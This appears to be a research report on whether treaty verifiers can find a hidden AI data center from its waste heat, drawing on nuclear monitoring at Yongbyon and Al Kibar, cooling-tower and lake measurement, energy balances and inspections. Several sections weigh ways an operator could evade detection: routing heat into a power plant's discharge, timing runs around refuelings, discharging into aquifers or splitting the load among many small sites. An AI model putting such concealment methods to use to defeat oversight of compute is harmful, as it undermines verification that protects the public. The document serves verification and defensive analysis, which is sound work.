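The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, saw no sign that North Korea's small reactor at Yongbyon was running from early December 2018 until July 2021. Cooling water then reappeared, and in August 2021 the agency concluded that the reactor seemed to have restarted, according to Janes' *North Korea appears to have restarted nuclear reactor at Yongbyon, says IAEA*. Jenny Town, director of the monitoring project 38 North, agreed but said in Dawn's *Renewed activity at North Korea nuclear reactor 'deeply troubling', IAEA says* that there was no way to know why it had been off. Floods in 2020 may have damaged the pump houses.

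Analysts watched the light-water reactor start up in late 2023. IAEA (2023) describes a strong flow of water from the reactor's cooling system from mid-October. Arms Control Wonk, a specialist blog, reported that 58 satellite images taken between October 10 and December 21 showed steady outflow from a second, larger outlet. At first the flow was consistent with tests done before a reactor starts. Later observations indicated that the water was warm, and about two months after first noticing the flow, the IAEA took this as a sign that the reactor had reached criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself.

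The light-water reactor then stopped for about a month in March and April 2024, according to Daily NK's *Satellite imagery suggests North Korea restarting test operations*. Part of the evidence that it had restarted was white foam where its cooling water entered the river. Daily NK's *North Korea expands nuclear capabilities* reports that the foam is visible only when an analyst enlarges the image.

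Analysts disagree about when the small reactor last stopped for refueling. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) says that the reactor's water discharge had stopped in May 2024, probably for refueling. The IAEA puts the refueling shutdown in August and the restart in mid-October, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea’s Yongbyon Site* (2025). Both shutdowns could have happened if the one in May was brief and had another cause. But the gap between May and August is about as long as the training run in the reference case, so an error of that size could hide a whole run.

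Winter images are less ambiguous. 38 North reported "significant ice melt" below the small reactor's outlet on December 24, 2024. An image from December 5, 2025, with snow on the ground, showed hot water leaving the cooling system and steam rising from the turbine building. At -10 °C, 20 MW of heat could keep at most 6 to 10 hectares free of ice. An opening that size would cover 600 to 1,000 of the 10 m pixels in a free satellite image.

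The 2026 reports again differ about the light-water reactor. Daily NK's *Satellite imagery shows Yongbyon nuclear complex in active modernization phase* interprets images from March 12 and 28 as showing discharge from both reactors. In mid-April, IAEA head Rafael Grossi cited the operation of a light-water reactor among signs of a growing weapons program, according to BusinessWorld's *UN watchdog says North Korea is boosting nuclear weapons capacity* (2026). But *IAEA discovers new uranium enrichment facility in North Korea* reports that Grossi later assessed that the reactor had resumed operation at the end of April after a pause. The accounts are compatible if the pause was short, or if the pumps ran while the reactor was off. Grossi also assessed that the small reactor was probably still in the operating cycle that began in October 2024.

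Nobody outside North Korea can check these inferences. The IAEA has had no inspectors there since 2009 and still relied on satellite images and open sources in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). The different signs at Yongbyon usually agree, which is reassuring, but outsiders have no operating log, so they can't tell how often analysts have missed a short run or shutdown.

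### A reactor building that stopped looking warm

North Korea renovated the small reactor's roof and outer walls in 2025. A thermal image from April 25, before the work, showed the area around the reactor at 22 to 23 °C, compared with an average of 19 °C, according to Daily NK's *North Korea installs thermal cladding at Yongbyon reactor*. Since the renovation, the building has shown no excess heat, and in some images it looks colder than the river. Daily NK's *Mystery at Yongbyon* describes thermal cladding as the most likely explanation. Daily NK suggests the cladding may be meant to block satellite surveillance.

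New insulation is plausible, but it doesn't prove that anyone meant to hide the heat. A shinier roof would also look colder in infrared, and in winter any well-insulated roof can be colder than river water at 8 °C. The earlier reading was not strong evidence of operation either, because sunlight can easily warm an ordinary roof by 3 or 4 K.

The river was much better evidence that the reactor was running. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2025) reports that images from April 30 to July 27 show warm water flowing into the Kuryong throughout the renovation. Even if the old roof covered 2,000 square metres and was 5 K warmer than the air, it would have lost only 0.1 or 0.2 MW, less than 1% of the reactor's heat. Insulating the roof could hide the building in thermal images, but nearly all the heat would still go into the river.

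That also weakens an earlier estimate of the light-water reactor's power. 38 North's *North Korea's Pursuit of an ELWR* (2024) found from high-resolution thermal images that the reactor's dome gave off less heat than the small reactor's building. It inferred that the light-water reactor, if it was running, was probably below its design power. That was a reasonable conclusion for a reactor still being tested, but the dome's temperature depends heavily on how well its concrete and any lining insulate it. The warm switchyard 38 North also noticed is better evidence that the electrical equipment was in use, though it could have been bringing power in or sending it out.

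### How many megawatts?

To calculate power from a warm discharge, an analyst needs both its flow and its temperature rise. According to *Multispectral Thermal Imager Project*, a page about an American research satellite, both must be measured before the discharge mixes with the surrounding water. For the small Yongbyon reactor, 20 MW would warm 0.5 cubic metres of water per second by about 10 K, or twice that flow by 5 K. A sharp thermal image might show the 10 K rise, but it can't show the flow. If the flow could be anywhere from 0.25 to 1 cubic metre per second, a 10 K rise could mean a power of 10 to 42 MW.

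Once the water has mixed, the analyst has to add up the extra warmth over the whole plume and estimate how deep the warm layer goes. A satellite measures only the surface temperature, and the depth depends on turbulence from the wind. If the layer is twice as thick as the analyst assumes, it contains twice as much extra heat as estimated.

Plutonium production is roughly proportional to a reactor's heat output, so knowing only that a reactor is running isn't enough to estimate how much plutonium it makes. A reactor like the small one at Yongbyon makes about 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, so it would produce about 5.4 kg in 300 days at 20 MW but only half as much at 10 MW. Estimating a data center's computing from its heat would be even less certain, because computing per megawatt varies so much between generations of chips.

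The size of pumps and pipes can give an upper limit on the heat they can carry away, sometimes before there is any heat to measure. In *North Korea Resuming Construction at the Yongbyon 50 MW(e) Reactor*, Lewis, Pollack and Schmerler (2022) used images from April and May 2022 to identify a new pipeline between a pump house on the river and the cooling loop of an unfinished reactor, where construction had stopped in 1994. They concluded that North Korea intended to finish the reactor, which would increase its plutonium production tenfold. The pipeline was strong evidence of a plan, but not of when or whether the reactor would run.

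### Syria's concealed cooling system

Syria tried to hide the most obvious signs of its reactor at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates in the east of the country. The reactor closely resembled the small one at Yongbyon and would have produced about 25 MW of heat. It had no cooling tower, and buried pipes connected the site to a pump house on the river. A plain outer shell with a false roof disguised the reactor building.

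American analysts had noticed the building in satellite images but were unsure of its purpose. The decisive evidence was photographs of the interior, which Israeli agents reportedly copied from a Syrian official's computer in early 2007. Israeli aircraft destroyed the site on September 6 of that year, before the reactor started. Syria denied that it was a reactor, but in 2011 the IAEA concluded that it very likely was. The agency had already noted that the site had enough pumping capacity to cool one, so the cooling system helped to confirm what the photographs had shown.

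Because the reactor never ran, nobody knows whether its heat would have stayed hidden. If the Euphrates was carrying 500 cubic metres per second, 25 MW of heat would have warmed it by about 0.01 K once mixed. In the much smaller river that Lau treats as typical, the same amount of heat discharged from one bank would warm less than 20 m of bank by more than 1 K. The thermal satellites of 2007 would probably have missed the discharge, but an aircraft or a photograph of water leaving the outlet might have revealed it.

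### Looking for an unknown outlet

The record at Yongbyon suggests that analysts can detect as little as 20 MW of heat if they know where the outlet is. It also helps that the river is fairly small and freezes in winter, that the water comes out where satellites can see it, and that commercial satellites photograph the site at least every few days. If the same heat left through a submerged diffuser in a large river or a deep fjord, there might be no foam, visible flow or melted ice. Zhang acknowledged in a footnote that a long pipe with many holes, laid in deep water, could in theory leave the surface no warmer than usual.

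Analysts did not discover Tomsk-7, Zheleznogorsk, Yongbyon or Al Kibar by tracing unexplained warm water to a secret reactor. The CIA had reports from former prisoners about Tomsk-7 and Zheleznogorsk before it photographed them, and American satellites had spotted construction at Yongbyon before its first reactor started. Al Kibar had no heat to detect. A warm outlet at Yongbyon is convincing evidence that a reactor is running partly because the reactors beside it are already known.

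As data centers need less power for the same computing, they may come to resemble modern enrichment plants, which spin uranium gas in centrifuges, more than reactors. Bernstein estimates that a centrifuge plant uses about a tenth as much energy as a diffusion plant of the same capacity and has about a tenth of the roof area. The Landsat satellites of the time could not detect the heat from such a plant. In August 2026, the IAEA identified a new centrifuge building at Yongbyon by matching satellite images to photographs that North Korean state media had published of Kim Jong Un's visit, rather than by detecting its heat, according to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026).

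## Could the heat be lost in the discharge of a power plant or factory?

Analysts can interpret a warm outlet at Yongbyon because they know there is a reactor beside it. An operator could exploit the same reasoning by putting an underground data center at a working power plant, so that analysts attribute its heat to the plant. Years of old images would already show the warm river, the cloud above the cooling towers and the hole in the winter ice, all correctly explained by the plant's normal operation, and the data center would only make these signs slightly larger.

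That makes an existing discharge the strongest case for hiding the heat, as long as nobody measures it precisely.

### How much 100 MW adds

Suppose a nuclear plant produces 3,000 MW of heat, turns 1,000 MW of it into electricity and releases the other 2,000 MW. A data center on the site turns 100 MW of that electricity back into heat. If the reactor's power stays the same, the heat discharged rises from 2,000 to 2,100 MW, or 5%, and exported electricity falls from 1,000 to 900 MW, or 10%. If the cooling water normally warms by 10 K, it would now warm by 10.5 K.

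A gas plant wastes less heat for the same electricity, so a data center's heat would be harder to hide in its discharge. *Assessment of Mechanical Draft Cooling Tower Thermal Emissions from Visual Images* (Sobecki, Garrett and colleagues, 2023) describes a gas plant in the southeastern United States that generates 500 to 900 MW of electricity and releases 400 to 700 MW of heat through its cooling tower. The table uses the lower end of both ranges. The last column shows the effect of a 20 MW data center, which could do the same computing if it were as efficient as Google's fifth Omaha building is projected to be.

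| Host | Normal discharge | Increase from 100 MW | Fall in exported electricity | Increase from 20 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant, 1,000 MW of electricity | 2,000 MW | 5% | 10% | 1% |
| Gas plant, 500 MW of electricity | 400 MW | 25% | 20% | 5% |
| Factory | 100 MW | 100% | None exported | 20% |

The gas plant could keep its exports from falling by generating 600 MW instead of 500. Its own waste heat would then rise to about 480 MW, and the data center would add 100 MW, so the tower would release 45% more heat than before. The plant would also burn about 20% more fuel.

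### Data centers beside nuclear plants

Companies already build data centers next to reactors, but they do it for the electricity. Talen Energy's *Powering Data* calls the company's campus at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania the world's first carbon-free data center campus of its kind. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, has a competing claim. Its *Digital Era of Nuclear Energy* dates the data center near its Kalinin plant, northwest of Moscow, to 2018.

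Susquehanna's two reactors each produce 3,952 MW of heat, according to Kris Yotam's wiki copy of the Wikipedia article *Susquehanna Steam Electric Station*. The plant turns about 2,500 MW of the total into electricity, leaving some 5,400 MW for two large cooling towers supplied from the river. The first data center on the campus had a capacity of 48 MW, according to GlobeSt's *Amazon Buys 1,200-Acre Data Hub at Nuke Plant in Pennsylvania* (2024). That is less than 1% of the plant's waste heat. The whole campus was designed for up to 960 MW, including 200 MW for a cryptocurrency site, according to World Nuclear News' *Talen sells carbon-free data centre to Amazon cloud company*. At 960 MW, the computers would be significant even at a plant this large, producing 18% as much heat as it discharges and using 38% of its electricity.

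The Kalinin nuclear power plant has four reactors that can each generate 1,000 MW of electricity, according to Global Energy Monitor's *Kalinin nuclear power plant*, so it must discharge roughly 8,000 MW of heat. The operator of the data center there claimed a capacity of 48 MW, or 0.6% of that heat, but Data Center Dynamics' *Rostelecom opens data center next to nuclear power plant* found that only 13.3 megavolt-amperes, roughly 13 MW, was installed when it opened. A separate 30 MW site at Kalinin has room for 30 containers of computers, each using up to 1 MW, according to Rosatom's *First customers connect their computing equipment to Rosenergoatom's data centre containers*.

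Neither plant shows whether masking works, because the data centers are declared and in plain view. Kaspersky (2020), in *From Udomlya with love and fresh electricity*, mentions seeing the one at Kalinin right next door during a tour of the plant. A data center can also share a plant's power supply without sharing its cooling system. Rosatom's containers have their own cooling, so their heat leaves from the containers rather than through the plant's towers. To hide its heat this way, a site would have to pipe it into the plant's cooling water.

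### How accurately can outsiders measure a plant's heat?

An observer can notice a 5% increase in the discharge only by measuring it with an error below 5% or by averaging many measurements. Published methods rarely come close to that accuracy without data from the plant.

The test by Sobecki and colleagues is the most useful because they knew the tower's true heat output. Eight cameras around the tower photographed its cloud at the same moment. Software outlined the cloud in each picture and combined the outlines into a three-dimensional volume. The researchers then ran a computer model of the exhaust at higher and higher temperatures until the simulated cloud was as large as the real one, which gave an estimate of the heat output. Over 289 cases, the estimates averaged 343 MW, while the true output averaged 378 MW. Individual estimates were wrong by an average of 103 MW, slightly more than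 the whole reference case.

Much of the error came from the weather data. A cloud lasts longer in air that is close to saturation, so the calculation depends on the gap between the air temperature and the dew point. An average error of 1 °C in that gap changes the estimated power by 17%. With weather data from six urban or military airfields, the estimates averaged 98% of the true power, but with data from five rural ones they averaged 79%. The researchers could tell which set worked better because they had the plant's records. Someone studying a foreign plant might have to guess which set to use. The 19-point difference between the two sets is almost four times the data center's 5%.

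Averaging 50 cases reduced the error to about 4.5%, apparently with the better weather data. An analyst who compares the same tower before and after a suspected start can also ignore any constant bias, but large random errors remain. If these are normally distributed, detecting a 5% increase at three times the expected error requires more than 800 cases before the suspected start and as many after. Detecting a 25% increase at a gas plant requires about 33 before and 33 after. Both figures assume that the plant's own output doesn't change, but this gas plant's discharge can vary by 300 MW.

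In *Multi-Modal Machine Learning to Predict the Energy Discharge Levels*, Sobecki, Deschaine and d'Entremont (2024) applied a neural network to the same 289 cases. It accounted for more than 95% of the variation in power, whereas the physical model had accounted for only 36% and had been wrong by up to 118%. However, the researchers gave the network details of the plant's operation, trained it on the plant's measured output, and had not tried it at another site. The result is good evidence of what a verifier could do with the plant's cooperation, but little evidence of what one could do without it.

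Thermal images of cooling towers have similar problems. The camera sees a mixture of warm air, fan blades and the tower's structure, so the measured temperature has to be corrected. Montanaro, Salvaggio and colleagues (2009), in *Radiometric modeling of mechanical draft cooling towers*, calculated corrections of roughly 1 to 9 K. Aleman and Garrett (2015), in *Operational Cooling Tower Model (CTTool v1.0)*, describe software that estimates heat output from such images. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency sponsored the work because towers at suspected weapons sites often run with their fans off and release little heat. In one test with the fan off, the model's typical error was 0.72 °C, almost as large as the average cooling of the water, 0.81 °C. As at Yongbyon, the analyst also has to know or estimate the water flow.

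Infrared images can show much larger changes in heat output. *Plant Vogtle cooling tower studies* reports that infrared images of the towers at a nuclear plant in Georgia clearly showed the exhaust temperature changing while one reactor was shutting down. A reactor of that size discharges more than 2,000 MW of heat at full power, over 20 times as much as the reference case.

### Lakes, ice and satellites

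Warm water in a lake rises to the surface, cools and sinks in small cells, which make a fine pattern of warmer and cooler patches. The pattern is stronger when the lake loses heat faster, so an analyst can use it as a signal of heat loss. In *Direct measurement of heat flux from cooling lake thermal imagery*, Garrett, Villa-Aleman and colleagues used more than a thousand thermal images taken from a boat on two power-plant lakes, and found correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9 between the pattern and the heat loss. At one lake the correlation was only 0.58 before they corrected for wind.

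One of the lakes belongs to the Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas, which releases about 4,500 MW into 13.3 square kilometres of water, an average of 340 watts per square metre. Another 100 MW would add 7.5 watts per square metre. The relationship they found implies that this would change the typical temperature variation within the pattern by about 0.003 °C, which is far smaller than the scatter in their data.

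Ice is more promising because it responds to heat over a whole winter. Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) and Savannah River National Laboratory studied a gas plant's cooling lake at Midland, Michigan, in the winter of 2008–2009. The aim was to monitor power plants in some foreign countries, according to RIT's *Scientists peer through frozen ‘cooling lake’ to gauge energy production*. The lake freezes because it is much larger than the gas plant needs. It was meant for a nuclear plant, but that plan was abandoned.

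Garrett, Casterline and Salvaggio, in *Thermodynamics of Partially Frozen Cooling Lakes*, simulated how much of the lake would be frozen on average at different heat loads:

| Heat entering the lake | Average ice cover |
|---|---|
| None | 96% |
| Half the actual amount | 75% |
| Actual amount (typically 200–500 MW) | 56% |
| Double | 20% |
| Triple | 6% |

Average ice cover falls so regularly as the plant releases more heat that it has been called a "fairly robust indicator of average power". If the plant was releasing 350 MW, another 100 MW would reduce average ice cover by about 10 percentage points, and a 5% increase in discharge would reduce it by about 2 points. However, the simulated average varied between 60 and 70% depending on assumptions about snow and infrared radiation from the sky, while the measured average was 64%. The modelling uncertainty was therefore about as large as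 the effect of a 100 MW data center. Single images are even less reliable, because measured ice cover went from 5% to 91% in eight days that February.

Satellites also provide usable images infrequently. Garrett's *Monitoring Waste Heat Rejection to the Environment via Remote Sensing* describes an American satellite project that observed five nuclear plants over about two years and obtained between 10 and 33 high-quality, clear images. *Assessment of MTI Water Temperature Thermal Discharge Retrievals with Ground Truth* compared images from that satellite with buoys near the Pilgrim nuclear plant in Massachusetts. Even after combining buoys, the error was 1.7 to 2.7 °C, while the 100 MW data center would warm the discharge of the 1,000 MW plant by only another 0.5 °C. Comparing the intake and outlet in the same image would cancel part of the error. But the Multispectral Thermal Imager Project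 noticed that some of the warm water at Pilgrim can drift back to the intake, which reduces the temperature difference between the two.

Some of these sensors are old, and a modern one could measure temperature better, but it still could not show how much electricity the plant was generating that day.

### Checking the energy balance

A verifier with access to the plant's meters doesn't have to find the extra heat in the river. Energy that enters the plant has to leave it, so for a nuclear plant running steadily

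reactor heat = exported electricity + discharged heat

where the discharged heat includes the electricity that the plant's own pumps and lights use. The data center moves 100 MW from exports to discharge. How visible that is depends on which quantity the verifier measures. The errors below are typical of good industrial instruments, not figures from a particular plant.

| | Without data center | With data center | Likely measurement error |
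|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor heat | 3,000 MW | 3,000 MW | 15–60 MW |
| Exported electricity | 1,000 MW | 900 MW | About 5 MW |
| Discharged heat | 2,000 MW | 2,100 MW | About 100 MW |

The electricity meter is by far the best instrument for detecting the data center, because the missing 100 MW is about 20 times the meter's error. A thermometer could easily detect the extra 0.5 K in the cooling water, but calculating the heat also requires the flow rate, which in such large pipes is often uncertain by about 5%, as much as the data center adds. Measuring how much water the towers evaporate is no better, because evaporation may carry away 60% of the heat on a cold day and 90% on a hot one, so water use varies considerably even at constant power.

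The plant would appear to be 30% efficient instead of 33%. Innocent causes, such as warm river water in summer or a worn turbine, usually reduce output by only a few percent. A 10% loss that lasted 100 days would need a better explanation, and an engineer could inspect the turbine.

At the gas plant, the fuel meter replaces the reactor measurement. If the 500 MW plant also loses 100 MW in its exhaust gases, it burns 1,000 MW of gas and is 50% efficient. If a hidden data center uses 100 MW of the plant's electricity, the plant exports only 400 MW and appears to be 40% efficient. An old plant might really be that inefficient, but a modern one would not.

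The energy balance for a factory has to include its products. An aluminium smelter that draws 500 MW is a plausible host because its load is large and nearly constant. But making a tonne of aluminium takes about 14 megawatt-hours, so diverting 100 MW for 100 days would reduce production by about 17,000 tonnes, a fifth of the smelter's output over that period. If the operator bought extra electricity instead, the electricity bill would be too high for the amount of metal produced.

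All of these checks depend on where the verifier draws the boundary. At Susquehanna, Amazon's 300 MW arrangement originally took electricity directly from the plant, before it reached the grid. Comparing the plant's generation with its deliveries to the grid would have shown a gap equal to the data center's consumption. Utility Dive reported a plan to move this supply to the grid side of the meter in spring 2026. The data center would then count as an ordinary grid customer and the gap would disappear, so the verifier would have to check the grid's deliveries to the data center instead. The article also says that federal regulators had rejected an agreement to expand the direct supply. In an open electricity market, diverting hundreds of megawatts draws attention even from people who are not concerned with AI treaties.

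A government hiding its own data center could falsify the records, but the false figures for fuel, electricity and cooling water would have to match one another and the records of everyone who supplies the plant or buys from it. Remote estimates, though rough, can help check these figures. *Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE* (2025) describes a method that uses satellite images of power plants' vapor clouds to estimate how much electricity the plants generate. The method was trained on reported generation in the United States, Europe and Australia. If a data center's heat enlarged the cloud, the method would tend to count it as extra generation. A plant that repeatedly seemed to generate more than it delivered would be worth inspecting if the discrepancy exceeded the method's error.

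Nuclear inspectors face a closely related problem when they check whether a reactor is running at its declared power. *Predicting the Power Level of a Nuclear Reactor by Combining Multiple Modalities* (Flynn, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) describes tests around an 85 MW research reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee (output from *Monitoring Power Levels of a Nuclear Reactor with Seismo-Acoustic Signals*). The researchers could infer the reactor's power from ground vibration and sound nearby. Changing weather affects how such signals relate to power, according to slides from the US Office of Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation R&D. Sensors like these could let a verifier check declared figures without relying on the operator's own meters.

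### When the host shuts down

The heat would be hardest to hide when the power plant or factory shuts down. A nuclear plant has to shut down to refuel every year or two, usually for several weeks. The decay heat of a 3,000 MW reactor falls to about 15 MW after a day and about 5 MW after a month. If the outlet were still releasing 100 MW, the reactor could not account for it. The data center would also need electricity from somewhere else, so a plant that should be drawing a modest amount for its own equipment would be importing more than 100 MW.

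When the host plant stops, an observer no longer has to detect the data center's heat as 5% of a large signal. Analysts have tracked about 20 MW of heat at Yongbyon's known outlet, and the reference data center would release five times as much. If the host is a gas plant that stops at night or on weekends, the observer could have a chance to look every week.

The operator could pause the computers whenever the host plant stopped, or fit a 100-day run between two refuelings. A plant with several reactors gives more cover, because its operators normally refuel them one at a time. At Kalinin, three reactors would still discharge about 6,000 MW of waste heat while the fourth was off, and the data center's 100 MW would be less than 2% of that.

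## What other evidence could expose or clear a suspected site?

A satellite can show that a vent or a stretch of river is warm, but not how many megawatts of heat are released there or what produces that heat. Instruments on the ground can measure the heat much better. The main difficulty is access, because most of these instruments can be used only with permission from the government under suspicion.

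| Measurement | Access it needs | What it adds to a satellite image |
|---|---|---|
| River temperature loggers | A riverbank, or a neighbor downstream | Works through cloud, day and night |
| Fiber-optic cable | Riverbed or lake bed for days or months | Locates an outlet to within a few metres |
| Well temperatures and water levels | Existing wells, or permission to drill | Finds heat that never reaches the surface |
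| Overflight | Airspace | Much smaller pixels, and a choice of hour |
| Inspection of an outlet or vent | Entry to the site or its edge | Heat output in megawatts |
| Declarations of large heat discharges | A treaty or national permits | Explains most warm places in advance |

### Thermometers in rivers and wells

The simplest instrument is a temperature logger, a small battery-powered thermometer fixed to the riverbed. The U.S. Geological Survey's *Longitudinal profiles of water temperature in Mill Creek, Mason County, Washington* used loggers checked against a reference accurate to 0.1 °C. That accuracy is ample for a river carrying 10 cubic metres per second, which 100 MW of waste heat would warm by 2.4 °C.

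At 100 cubic metres per second, the rise is only 0.24 K, and the weather becomes the main problem. Suppose the natural difference between an upstream and a downstream logger varies by 0.5 K from day to day. Detecting the rise then takes about 78 days of readings before the computers start and 78 days while they run, by the same rule as for repeated satellite images. The second period fits within a 100-day run, but the loggers must already have been in the river for the first. Where the river crosses a border, a downstream neighbor could measure the water temperature without permission, though the readings would include heat from every town and power plant upstream.

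A fiber-optic cable can measure temperature along its whole length. An instrument at one end sends laser pulses into the glass, which scatters a little light back. The balance of wavelengths in that light depends on the temperature, and the return time gives the distance. Selker, van de Giesen and colleagues (2006), in *Fiber optics opens window on stream dynamics*, laid a cable along a small stream in Luxembourg and measured every metre of it to within 0.01 °C, averaged over an hour. The temperature jumped at four places where groundwater entered. The size of each jump also showed how much water was coming in:

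inflow ÷ stream flow = (T_downstream − T_upstream) ÷ (T_inflow − T_downstream)

The same equation can estimate the flow from a hidden outlet. If a river flowing at 100 cubic metres per second warms by 0.24 K after water 10 K warmer enters it, the inflow is about 2.5 cubic metres per second. The estimate requires the water to be fully mixed, which takes about 9 km in Lau's example. Nearer the outlet, a cable along the bank would pass through the warm plume.

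The cable can also help rule out a natural cause. In Luxembourg, the groundwater cooled the stream in the afternoon and warmed it at night. Cooling water taken from a river and returned to it is warmer than the river at every hour.

The U.S. Geological Survey's *Fiber-Optic Distributed Temperature Sensing of Hydrologic Processes* (2025) describes a nine-day survey in 2020 of about 1 km of shoreline at a naval complex in Bremerton, Washington. This is encouraging evidence that the method works beside a military base, although the base's own government did the measuring. According to the fact sheet, the work is labor-intensive, and shade or still pools can look like groundwater. A cooperative government might be able to save some of the labor by sharing existing cables. *Distributed fiber-optic temperature sensing for hydrologic systems* describes measuring lake-bottom temperatures with communication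 cables already in place.

The companion paper also describes a temperature profile down a disused mine shaft 1,400 m deep. Such profiles matter most where the heat goes into an aquifer and satellites have nothing to detect. A layer several kelvin warmer than the ground above and below it suggests that warm water has moved in. The direction of flow also matters, and fiber can help here. In *Evidence of localized groundwater flow during thermal response test* (2025), researchers heated four boreholes, used fiber to record the temperature all the way down each one, and found signs of groundwater moving past at particular places.

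Water levels are better than temperature for timing, because they respond to new pumps long before any warmth arrives. A verifier with a water company's records could look for the date of that change without visiting the suspected site.

### Flights and inspections

The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020), the host country received 72 hours' notice and could not put any area off limits, and the aircraft could carry infrared scanners with a ground resolution of 50 cm. At that resolution, a vent 10 m square fills 400 pixels.

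The Open Skies Treaty requires three days' notice before an observation flight. In that time an operator could switch off the computers and let a vent cool, but a lake mixed to a depth of 10 m would still hold about 80% of its extra heat when the aircraft arrived. The United States left the treaty in 2020, Russia left in 2021 and China never joined, so an AI agreement would need its own right to make observation flights.

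Inspectors at an outlet need only a flow meter and two thermometers to calculate the heat output. In a close precedent from nuclear inspection, the IAEA describes a monitor that uses a research reactor's coolant flow and heat extraction to calculate how much plutonium the reactor produces. Inspectors can read such a device remotely, which reduces the number of visits.

Declarations make inspections more useful. For research reactors, PNNL, a US national laboratory, recommends combining frequent declarations with short-notice or unannounced inspections, so the operator must commit to a figure without knowing whether anyone will check it. An AI agreement could require the same for every heat discharge above, say, 10 MW. Any undeclared outlet above that threshold would then be a violation, and the verifier would not have to prove that it served a data center. Green Mountain's permit in Norway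 shows how informative such figures can be.

An honest operator could use the same measurements to clear a suspected factory, for instance by stopping the furnaces for a day while inspectors check that the heat stops too.

Inspectors would also need the right to search a wide area, because the outlet may be far from the computers. Wasil and colleagues point to the nuclear test-ban treaty, which is not yet in force but would allow inspections covering up to 1,000 square kilometres. A circle of that area is 36 km across, large enough to include a bunker, its pipeline and the river at the other end.

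### How many leads would be false?

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose that one hidden data center lies among 10,000 warm anomalies, and that a test flags 90% of real sites and 1% of everything else. It will flag about 100 innocent places and probably the real one. Adding more tests with the same error rates, each independent of the others, changes the picture quickly:

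| Tests a lead has passed | Real sites left, on average | False leads left | Chance that a lead is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9,999 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 100 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1 | 45% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 99% |

The second test makes the search practical. Wasil and colleagues cite New START, a US–Russian arms treaty that allowed 18 inspections a year. At that rate, visiting every place flagged by one test would take more than five years. Using two tests would leave about two places to visit, but would raise the risk of missing the real site from 10% to 19%.

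But the two tests have to be wrong for different reasons. A foundry that looks warm in one thermal image will look warm in the next. If half of the 100 false leads really release that much heat, a second heat measurement would leave about 50 of them instead of one. Records of electricity or chip purchases make a better second test, because most foundries don't buy AI chips.

Declarations shorten the list of anomalies to test. If they accounted for 9,000 of the 10,000 anomalies, the first test would leave about 10 false leads.

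With the same error rates, if the verifier starts with even odds that a site is a data center, one negative test lowers the probability to about 9%, and a second independent one lowers it to about 1%. But a normal river temperature is no reason to clear a site that could be using an aquifer instead.

### Chips, electricity and people

Three proposals for verifying AI agreements differ in how much they rely on heat. Wasil and colleagues are the most hopeful about infrared imaging, although they list burial and underwater discharge as ways to evade it. They recommend a "Swiss cheese" approach, in which each method compensates for weaknesses in the others.

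Baker and colleagues propose six main layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They list infrared images among 15 supplementary methods that they consider too limited or too easy to circumvent to rely on. They add in a footnote that building underground would probably cost more and involve more accomplices, who are potential whistleblowers.

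Scher and Thiergart say that infrared satellites may detect data centers in use and could be ready within a year. They also list geophysical sensors that detect underground construction, but warn that these may not distinguish a data center from any other tunnel. They mainly advise tracking chips rather than searching for buildings, because fewer than 20 factories make advanced chips.

For a buried site, Baker and colleagues' ranking seems to fit the physics best. Infrared works well if the heat leaves through outdoor equipment or a small lake, and poorly if it goes into a deep aquifer. But their chip-based layers still need substantial research before they can be relied on, while thermal satellites are already in orbit, so for the next few years heat may matter more than its rank suggests.

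Heat evidence is stronger when other evidence supports it. Chip records can show whether a country has enough untraced chips to make a warm lake suspicious. Electricity records can show a large load that never varies, though Koopmanschap and Barten note that this needs the utility's cooperation and that many other customers look similar. They cite estimates of between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, and 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. A site with its own generators would not appear in utility records, but generators that burn fuel would add more waste heat.

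Human sources may be the most valuable evidence, as they were at Tomsk-7 and Zheleznogorsk. Baker and colleagues count 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including the people who built the data centers. They expect automation to reduce the number of people needed, which would weaken this kind of evidence. Construction and maintenance crews may be harder to replace than programmers.

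### Splitting the load

An operator could divide the 100 MW among many sites, each with a weaker signature. The table uses the closed-lake limit and the dry-air example, and assumes 1,000 H100s per megawatt at each site. The last column scales up the record of Meta's Llama 3 training run, cited by Teague and colleagues, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips.

| Sites | Lake surface 1 K warmer, at each | Dry exhaust air, at each | Interruptions at each |
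|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 MW | 2.9 km² | 5,500 m³/s | 47 a day |
| 10 of 10 MW | 29 hectares | 550 m³/s | 5 a day |
| 100 of 1 MW | 3 hectares | 55 m³/s | 1 every two days |

At 1 MW, heat is nearly useless for finding an unknown site, so the operator would not need to build underground.

But every site needs a building, a power supply, a fast network link and someone to replace failed parts. More sites also mean more chances of discovery. If a verifier has a probability p of finding any one of n sites, and the sites are independent, the probability of finding at least one is

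1 − (1 − p)^n

If there are 100 sites and each has a 3% chance of being found, the chance of finding at least one is 95%. With 10 sites, each would need a 26% chance of being found to reach the same 95%. One small site might look like a minor violation, but its network links and delivery records could lead to the others.

The split works technically only if distant sites can train one model together well enough. Scher and Thiergart note that Google had trained Gemini across several data centers by 2024. They consider a run split among 20 sites, each with 5,000 H100s and drawing about 6 MW, and argue that a government could easily afford a cost increase of, for example, 30%. In November 2025, Microsoft announced a dedicated fiber network joining data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 1,000 km apart, for shared training. Those are enormous sites with excellent connections, so they are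 only weak evidence that a hundred hidden sites would work as well. Still, Koopmanschap and Barten count training over slower connections among the trends that will make compute limits harder to enforce.

Baker and colleagues also think decentralized training is a problem for site searches, but that whistleblowers and records of who holds each chip could still work if an operator used many small clusters.

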